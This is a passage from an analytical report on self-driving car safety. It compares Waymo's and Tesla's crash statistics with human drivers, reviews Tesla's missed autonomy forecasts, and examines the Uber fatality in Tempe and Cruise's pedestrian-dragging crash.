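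Dolgov says each method gave a big boost but none was enough. A modern network that goes straight from sensor data to steering can produce a great demonstration almost at once, he says, but "the really hard problems are in that remaining 0.0001%". Taken literally, those are the problems left after a system is 99.9999% reliable. He gave no unit, but one failure per million miles is about the rate at which human drivers have injury crashes. His account agrees with that of Karpathy, who worked at a rival company, which makes it more believable. However, Dolgov has an interest in this view, since Waymo spent 15 years building maps, simulators and checks around its networks, and some newer competitors claim to need far less.

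### Help from a distance

Waymo's cars need remote assistance more often than once in a hundred trips. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter.

If every stop counted as a failure, the cars would have about 2.3 nines of reliability per mile. Yet they have crashes that seriously injure or kill someone only about once in 90 million miles, or nearly eight nines. The comparison is crude, because a stop may only be a request to confirm what the software has already worked out. But it shows how much of its safety Waymo achieved without getting the driving right every time.

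Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely. Whether a car that relies on remote assistance counts as fully autonomous matters mainly for settling old bets on self-driving forecasts.

### Crash rates against human drivers

In 2025, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published the latest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. The results eWeek lists include 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

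The results in two newer sets of figures have not been peer reviewed. Waymo's safety page, which uses the published method, covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. A July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

| Source and outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
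|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| IIHS: any crash people would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| IIHS: non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the IIHS figures are 60% to 75% for all crashes and 68% to 89% for injuries. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if random variation in that count were the only source of error, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

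The hardest step in such a comparison is deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, companies had to report every contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including minor scrapes that human drivers wouldn't report. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. Their judgments were subjective but erred toward including too many crashes, since only about two thirds of those they marked as a definite yes had any recorded police involvement.

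Waymo's cars improve most on human drivers in the kinds of crashes that depend most on the car's own driving. In the IIHS data, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, but other drivers rear-ended them only 40% less often, and that second difference could be due to chance. According to Waymo's page, nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear.

Critics have mostly attacked the human benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) considered it "way too low". Vance's readers had already objected that the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this, but think it is worth asking separately how Waymo compares with the way people drive and with how well a person could drive. Other critics, in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), add that the average human-driven car is old,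 so the gap may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

Insurance data provide fairly good evidence against the second criticism. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Emergency braking also mainly prevents rear-end crashes, while Waymo's largest gains are at intersections. The first criticism stands, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, which leaves their crash rate unknown. Waymo compares its cars with such a driver only in simulated scenes.

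The choice of streets can affect the comparison even more than the choice of drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving, and raises its benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Measured against their IIHS benchmark, Waymo's 90% reduction in the city would shrink to 47%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its count includes slight injuries that nobody reports to the police. When Teoh and colleagues apply their own counting method to both Waymo and human drivers, they still find a reduction of about 76%. Both analyses find that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes, but the size of the reduction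 depends heavily on the benchmark.

Waymo's injury figures also look better because its cars are often empty. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody aboard, and 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Outsiders still depend on Waymo for its mileage, because no national rule requires companies to publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. This method cannot give a crash rate, but its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections. All of these results describe only the places where Waymo drives, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say are limited to urban roads it has already mapped.

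### Whether the miles suffice to judge deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275-million-mile threshold. It had driven about 50 million miles in the previous three months, so it must have passed the threshold in early July. But that threshold applies only to a test with no deaths, and it is based on a comparison with a national average that includes freeways.

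The IIHS data provide a better benchmark. Human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles through the end of 2024. At the human rate it would have had about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time, so the absence of fatal crashes proved very little.

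At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymos were in at least two in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Neither crash looks like the Waymo's fault, but both count here because the human rate also includes every driver involved, regardless of blame. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about one time in 16, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately. At 200 million miles a year, it may have enough quite soon if the count stays low.

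### Failures that appeared after deployment

Waymo had a series of embarrassing failures despite its good crash statistics, and several of them involved no crash. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman complains that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that downplays such cases.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop sign. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus that had done both, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then counted 19 illegal passes in about three months, at least five of them after Waymo had changed its software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars, which meant updating their software again. The district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation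 Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

Every learner driver in America reads about stopped school buses. They were rare only relative to Waymo's experience, which by then included over 100 million miles without a driver. The episode casts doubt on the idea that a company can learn to handle rare situations one at a time, because Waymo knew exactly which situation it had to fix and had a school district willing to help.

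On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights, and Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked them. The company later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and they sent so many requests at once that the answers came too slowly. Waymo suspended the service, resumed it the next day, and within the week announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation.

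One staff member can assist many cars only if the cars need help at different times, and in a blackout they all need it at once. No amount of driving by a small fleet would have revealed this problem, because the staff could easily have handled a dozen cars needing help together.

Stalled cars are more dangerous when they block an ambulance. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) mentions a report that a Waymo blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It notes that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must send to the federal government, which cover collisions. A fleet could therefore improve on every crash measure while delaying ambulances more often. Waymo's crash record in California did improve in the third quarter of 2026, when contacts of any kind fell to 201 from 291 the quarter before, even though its cars drove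 18% more miles.

Waymo has also had trouble on freeways. It stopped using them in the spring of 2026 and began a gradual return more than two months later, at the end of July. California's DMV then imposed the freeway ban that Kelety reported in November.

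## Tesla's yearly forecasts of full self-driving

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made at least one dated promise about self-driving every year from 2013 to 2026, while Waymo's leaders made only a few in total. Most of Musk's promises were about the cars Tesla sells to the public, on roads all over the country, a much larger promise than a taxi service in part of Phoenix. The table gives a selection from his earnings calls, interviews and public appearances. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for software that steers, brakes and navigates on nearly all roads. In customers' cars, it is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise.

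| Made | Forecast | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas will drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Autopilot, a Level 2 system for highways |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Level 2 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive. In February 2018 Musk promised it within six months and missed again |
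| Spring 2017 | Owners will be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2019 | Level 2 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | No robotaxis. A few owners were testing FSD under their own supervision |
| January 2021 | Cars will drive themselves more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | The supervised test version |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release | End of 2022 | Every North American buyer of FSD could use it, under supervision |
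| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Level 2 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Taxis in both states with employees aboard, and tests without them in Austin |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | The service opened on 22 June with an employee in each car |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | About 1,600 cars on Texas's register in late November |
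| June 2025 | A new Tesla will drive itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met, on a trip of about 15 miles |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half of the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in late November |

In a 2017 TED interview, Musk said that nobody should sleep in a car that works 99.9% of the time, because it might crash one time in a thousand. He still expected owners to be asleep at the wheel in about two years. In February 2019 he said it was "not a question mark" that a Tesla would make whole trips without an intervention by the end of that year.

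Regulation explains little of the delay, although Musk often made his dates conditional on regulators' approval. California requires companies to test with safety drivers before they can run driverless cars, and Tesla had logged 562 test miles there since 2016, compared with more than 13 million for Waymo, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). When Tesla started a taxi service in Texas, where the rules were much looser, it still put an employee in every car.

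The forecasts may not have been serious estimates. Investors sued Tesla over them in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case the next year, accepting the company's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery". If that defence is right, the missed dates are weak evidence of how hard it is to automate driving.

### Learning from owners' cars

Tesla planned to reach full autonomy by using its customers' cars as a test fleet. Customers would buy cars fitted with cameras and a computer, pay for the driving software, and supervise it as safety drivers do. The cars would record unusual situations, and engineers would train the next version of the software on the recordings. Once the software was reliable enough, an update would let owners stop supervising.

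Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, written after Tesla unveiled a robotaxi in October 2024, makes a good case for this plan while accepting that Musk's dates were wrong and that Waymo was far ahead. Waymo's cars then reportedly cost $200,000 each, mainly because of lidar. Cameras are cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which supply data that Waymo cannot match. The article also cites what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson of AI research: general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat systems that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. If that holds for driving, Waymo's mixture of learned networks and hand-designed structure could work better for years but stop improving before it reaches Level 5.

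The fleet's size is an advantage. Tesla says its more than 3 million US cars drive over 30 billion miles a year. That is about 150 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars cover at their 2026 pace. In Koopman's unfavourable case, where each kind of surprise occurs once in 100 billion miles, Waymo would encounter a given kind about once in 500 years and Tesla's fleet about once in three years. Under the 1/*k*² law, engineers with 150 times the miles would get about 12 times as far down the list of faults. If they could fix everything they found, that would add roughly one nine of reliability.

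This calculation assumes that Tesla learns of every odd event its cars encounter, but the cars film far more than they can send, so software selects which clips to upload. Crashes, swerves and driver takeovers are obvious triggers. If a car misreads a scene without incident, it may not trigger an upload, and the engineers then never see the clip. Remote assistance has the same weakness.

Supervision also hides failures. When a driver takes over early and prevents a crash, no one can prove there would have been one. Drivers also take over because they are nervous or have changed their minds about the route, so many takeovers are not evidence about the software. Crash rates don't isolate the software's performance either. If the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and attentive drivers catch 999 in 1,000 of them, there will be a crash every 10 million miles. If the software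 improves tenfold, to one error every 100,000 miles, but drivers grow complacent and catch only 99 in 100, the crash rate will be the same. Yet without a driver, the first car would crash ten times as often as the second.

Owners can also use FSD almost anywhere, so its operational design domain is nearly unlimited. Tesla's fleet encounters rare situations faster than Waymo's partly because it can encounter more kinds of them. Waymo needed to handle only the rare situations that occur in the districts it chose, so video of a snowy mountain pass would have helped it little in Phoenix.

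Even a fault that engineers know well can persist. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026) reports that FSD again failed to stop at an active railroad crossing, a problem it says Tesla had known about for years. More data also cannot recover what a camera missed because of glare. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD behaves in sun glare, fog and dust, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars. Regulators have found evidence that the software can fail to detect when its view has worsened, and that in some crashes it did not warn the driver in time, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. They have since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*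 describes as a sign that the defect may be real and significant.

### The 2016 video

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X that seemed to drive itself. Rinehart (2024) reports in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* that a Tesla engineer has since testified that he helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge. Rinehart adds that the car had crashed.

One perfect drive is weak evidence even when nobody has selected it, as with Karpathy's ride around Palo Alto. A film is weaker still, because the crew can choose which drive to show. If a car completes a route on one attempt in five, a crew that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean run. To judge the car, a viewer would need to know how many attempts there were, how often someone intervened and whether engineers had prepared the car for that route, but the finished video shows none of this.

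The coast-to-coast drive that Musk promised the same year would have been more impressive but not much more informative. The drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles. By the 3/*F* rule, completing it once without an intervention would show with 95% confidence only that the car needs help less than once every 930 miles or so.

### From Austin to eight cities

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 with invited passengers in ordinary Model Ys. A safety monitor employed by Tesla sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. Passengers' videos showed cars entering the wrong lane and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the opening. A Bay Area service followed in July, with the monitor in the driver's seat.

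On 22 January 2026, eight years after the first date Musk gave for complete autonomy, Tesla began to carry passengers in Austin with no safety monitor aboard. In March, Jalopnik reported that an independent tracker had never recorded more than eight such cars, and had recorded only four in the previous month. Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April, three Florida cities in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

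The fleet then grew quickly. Texas's register of the automated vehicles that each company may run listed 42 Teslas in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). On 25 November it listed 1,556, including 822 Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Waymo had 1,321 a week earlier. Registered cars may be parked or still in testing, so mileage is a better measure of the service. Tesla's cars had driven 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October, and the live counter on its website rose by another half a million in the following week, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). That weekly increase is about a seventh of Waymo's weekly mileage in the spring.

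Starting in 2024, Tesla rebuilt FSD around end-to-end learning, in which a neural network turns camera images into steering and braking. Tesla's service went from no driverless miles to millions within a year without using lidar, which is good evidence that the newer software is much better and weakens the claim that cameras could never be enough.

But Tesla removed its monitors much as Waymo had removed its drivers. It chose districts totaling about 1,370 square miles, put employees in the cars first, and kept the driverless cars off highways. It has not sent an update that frees millions of owners from supervising their cars, which are still at Level 2. Tesla's Bay Area taxis still have safety drivers because Tesla has no permit to carry passengers there without them.

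Tesla also relies on remote staff more heavily than Waymo says it does. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found five reports of crashes in which a remote driver was steering, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. The crashes were minor. *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (UA.News, 2026) lists one into a dumpster at about 1 mph and another into a metal fence at 8 mph. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its staff advise the cars but had not driven them remotely. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote drivers take over, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the driving its software does.

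### What the crash figures can support

The widely repeated claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash far more often than people do relies on crash rates that are not comparable. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) compares nine robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. Tesla's count includes contacts at walking pace that few drivers would report to the police, and some of them were other drivers' fault. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) uses Tesla's own estimate of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The comparison also errs in Tesla's favour, because monitors were aboard for most of the robotaxis' miles and could stop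 the car before it hit something.

Comparing the robotaxis with their own earlier record is fairer, since the company and the reporting rule stay the same. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September 2026, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. He concludes that crashes grew faster than mileage, but Tesla's mileage figures suggest they grew more slowly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim in late July of 380,000 driverless miles with no "notable" incident. By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million. That is roughly one crash every 45,000 miles through July and one every 100,000 miles afterwards. With so few crashes, the improvement could be partly luck.

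Most of the crashes were minor. Across all 43 robotaxi reports, including those on cars with monitors aboard, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Four of the eight Cybercab crashes, including both that caused injuries, involved test cars with steering wheels and drivers. Tesla withheld its descriptions of those four crashes as confidential.

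Tesla claims in its safety report that its 3.1 million driverless miles involved no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. According to Tesla Mag, the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact, so it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's published injury rates include crashes regardless of who caused them, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

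The airbag figure is more useful. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 airbag crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right for the slow streets its cars use, a fleet no better than human drivers would have had only about a 2% chance of having none. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo. A fleet with twice Waymo's rate of airbag crashes would still have about a one in six chance of having none in 3.1 million miles. Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its own city comparisons because it has driven too few miles there. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about 1% of Kalra and Paddock's threshold.

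Tesla has far more data on supervised driving. EVXL quotes Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash every 6.36 million miles with the software engaged, against one every 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. Tesla argues that comparing its own cars with one another is the most valid method, since the same sensors record every crash. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains that the company also counts crashes that happen shortly after FSD switches off. This answers an old suspicion that the software disengages just before impact so that the crash isn't attributed to it.

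The reporting rules match in that comparison, but the driving conditions may not, because owners decide when to use the software and may well drive the difficult stretches themselves. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, while miles per collision fell even in Tesla's own reports. Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is weaker still, because the company had to estimate national highway and city rates from the proportions in its own fleet. It accepts that the result may be too high or too low. Supervised FSD may well be safer than driving without it, which would benefit owners, but that would not show how the cars would perform unsupervised.

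Tesla relies on the same distinction in its defence. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road, and by December it had 62 complaints. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla responds to such cases by saying it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself. That is a fair point about responsibility, but by making it Tesla also concedes that owners do not yet have what Musk forecast. In November 2026 Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes with Autopilot or FSD on, but redactions in the federal records leave the software's role unclear.

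The robotaxis face separate inquiries. On the day Cybercab rides started, NHTSA began auditing how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency opened a petition alleging that robotaxis speed past schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA has committed only to deciding whether to investigate. If the allegation is right, Tesla has a problem much like Waymo's with school buses.

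### When a forecast keeps slipping

Brin's five-year forecast for Google was about three years too early, but a single miss like that could come from bad luck or one wrong assumption. Musk set the end of 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 as dates for some form of full self-driving and missed all six. If each forecast had independently had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of missing all six would have been 1 in 64, and he claimed much better odds than 50%.

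The forecasts weren't independent, because the same unsolved problem could make several in a row fail. But a forecaster who has missed twice should suspect such a problem and allow more time in the next forecast. Musk instead shortened his timelines, from three years in 2013 to usually about two from 2015 to 2017, and from late 2018 he nearly always named the end of the current year or the next.

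Real progress may have encouraged these forecasts. Under a power law, a team can make its software visibly better every year and still have most of the work left. Someone who judges by how much the latest version has improved will keep concluding that the work is almost finished. Forecasts based on the gap between the measured and required failure rates would have given later dates, but a supervised fleet's failure rate is hard to measure.

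Musk's forecasts became more accurate when they were about something small. The Austin service opened in the promised month, and Tesla removed the first safety monitors seven months later. Cybercab production began in April 2026, as he had said it would, though very slowly. The dates for owners' cars still slip. In July 2025 Musk said he was confident owners would be able to add their cars to the taxi fleet in 2026. In October 2026 Tesla said they would be able to in 2027.

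## Uber, Cruise and Argo AI

Waymo and Tesla missed their deadlines and carried on, but three other well-known programmes ended. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024. Rare situations contributed to all three endings, but so did decisions the companies could have made differently.

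### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with an Uber employee at the wheel. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and nothing blocked the view. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

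The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
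| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. It then couldn't calculate the object's speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the classification then held for a moment, the software predicted that the object, now classified as a vehicle or bicycle, would travel along the lane next to the car's. Neither prediction put Herzberg in front of the car, although she was walking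 across the road the whole time. Her positions over three seconds, plotted without any classification, would have formed a line heading into the car's lane.

Uber had also not programmed the software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

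With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to give the software time to check that a hazard was real and the safety driver time to take over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. When it ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would just reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

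The delay alone made only a small difference, because Uber's other limits on braking were so tight. Uber capped both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. According to NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and traveling at 43 mph when the software registered the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within both limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Without the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph, which gives a pedestrian a much better chance of surviving. Most of the opportunity to save her came in the four seconds before the software registered the emergency, when it had detected her but was predicting the wrong path.

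Uber worried that false alarms could make its self-driving cars brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars, another vehicle had hit the Uber from behind. But a company that suppresses emergency braking to avoid false alarms needs another way to respond to real emergencies.

### How rare the situation was

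A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is an unusual combination of ordinary things, like Koopman's person holding a stop sign. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if they completed the 11.2-mile loop each time, so the situation looks at first like an edge case that had not come up in all that driving.

But people often cross roads away from crosswalks. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, along with signs against crossing there. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Uber therefore knew of the risk from its test driving but had not built that knowledge into the software.

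Discarding the past positions was a more general fault, because it could have affected any object that was hard to classify, such as a wheelchair or a loaded cart. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's positions when its class changed, which should help with all of these objects. In Koopman's unfavourable case, by contrast, each fix removes one of 100,000 kinds of surprise. A single accident can look like part of the long tail even though engineers could have found the fault behind it by examining how the software handles uncertainty.

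In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software would be tested on. Uber also reported that dropping the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

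### The safety driver and the company

Uber relied on its operator to catch whatever the software missed. During the trip she streamed a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk management, Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight among the contributing factors.

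Her lapse was easy to foresee. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB cites decades of research, from industrial control to aviation, which found that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse as its failures become rarer. Improving the software from one failure in ten trips to one in a thousand therefore makes its human backup less reliable, so safety may improve by much less than a hundredfold.

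Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Two other safeguards were missing by then. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed the second so that it could run more cars. It also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her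 at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research group, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

Removing a safeguard can undo years of work on the software. If the safeguard would have caught 99 in 100 of the emergencies that the others missed, removing it makes failures 100 times as common. Uber's safeguards were not fully independent, but the Volvo braking system that Uber had disabled did not depend on the attention of the safety driver, who was watching television.

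The NTSB attributed these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

Uber had been testing in five locations before the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it used only a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, with two people in each car, and it was still limited to that loop when the NTSB completed its report in November 2019. Uber expected to need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place, but in December 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The sale came nearly three years after the crash, so the crash can't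 fully explain it, but Uber had lost much of its lead time and most of its testing as a result of the crash.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise got further than Uber, and by 2023 it was running driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her 20 feet, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). She was injured but survived.

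Cruise commissioned a two-part investigation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a 109-page report, largely about who knew what and whom they told. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote an 86-page technical analysis, published with redactions. Koopman (2024) drew on both parts for his study of the crash.

Exponent found that the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). As a result, the car drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

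Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible because it clears the road, and it is a standard way for a Level 4 car to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured the woman further, because it was safe only if the software was right about where she was. Engineers who design a fallback have to consider what happens when the software is wrong about the scene, since that is when the car is most likely to need the fallback.

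The Cruise crash is easier to call an edge case than Herzberg's. Cars hit pedestrians and robotaxis pull over, but very few drivers ever have another car throw a person under theirs, so a company would have to drive a very long way to see it happen. Even so, most people would know without practice that if someone in front of their car suddenly disappears, they should not move until they know where she is. In both crashes, the software failed to track a person's position accurately.

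Cruise could have protected her with a rule that did not require foreseeing the whole sequence of events. For example, after any impact that might involve a person, the car could stay still until a remote assistant had looked through its cameras. This rule would cover thousands of different collisions, but it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic when nobody had been hit. It would also work only if the software recognized that a person might have been hit. Several parts of the system are more likely to fail together in a collision, so one part may not catch another's mistake.

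### What Cruise told the regulators

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise, one of the department's objections was that the company did not tell officials, when it met them the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, also suspended Cruise's permission to operate.

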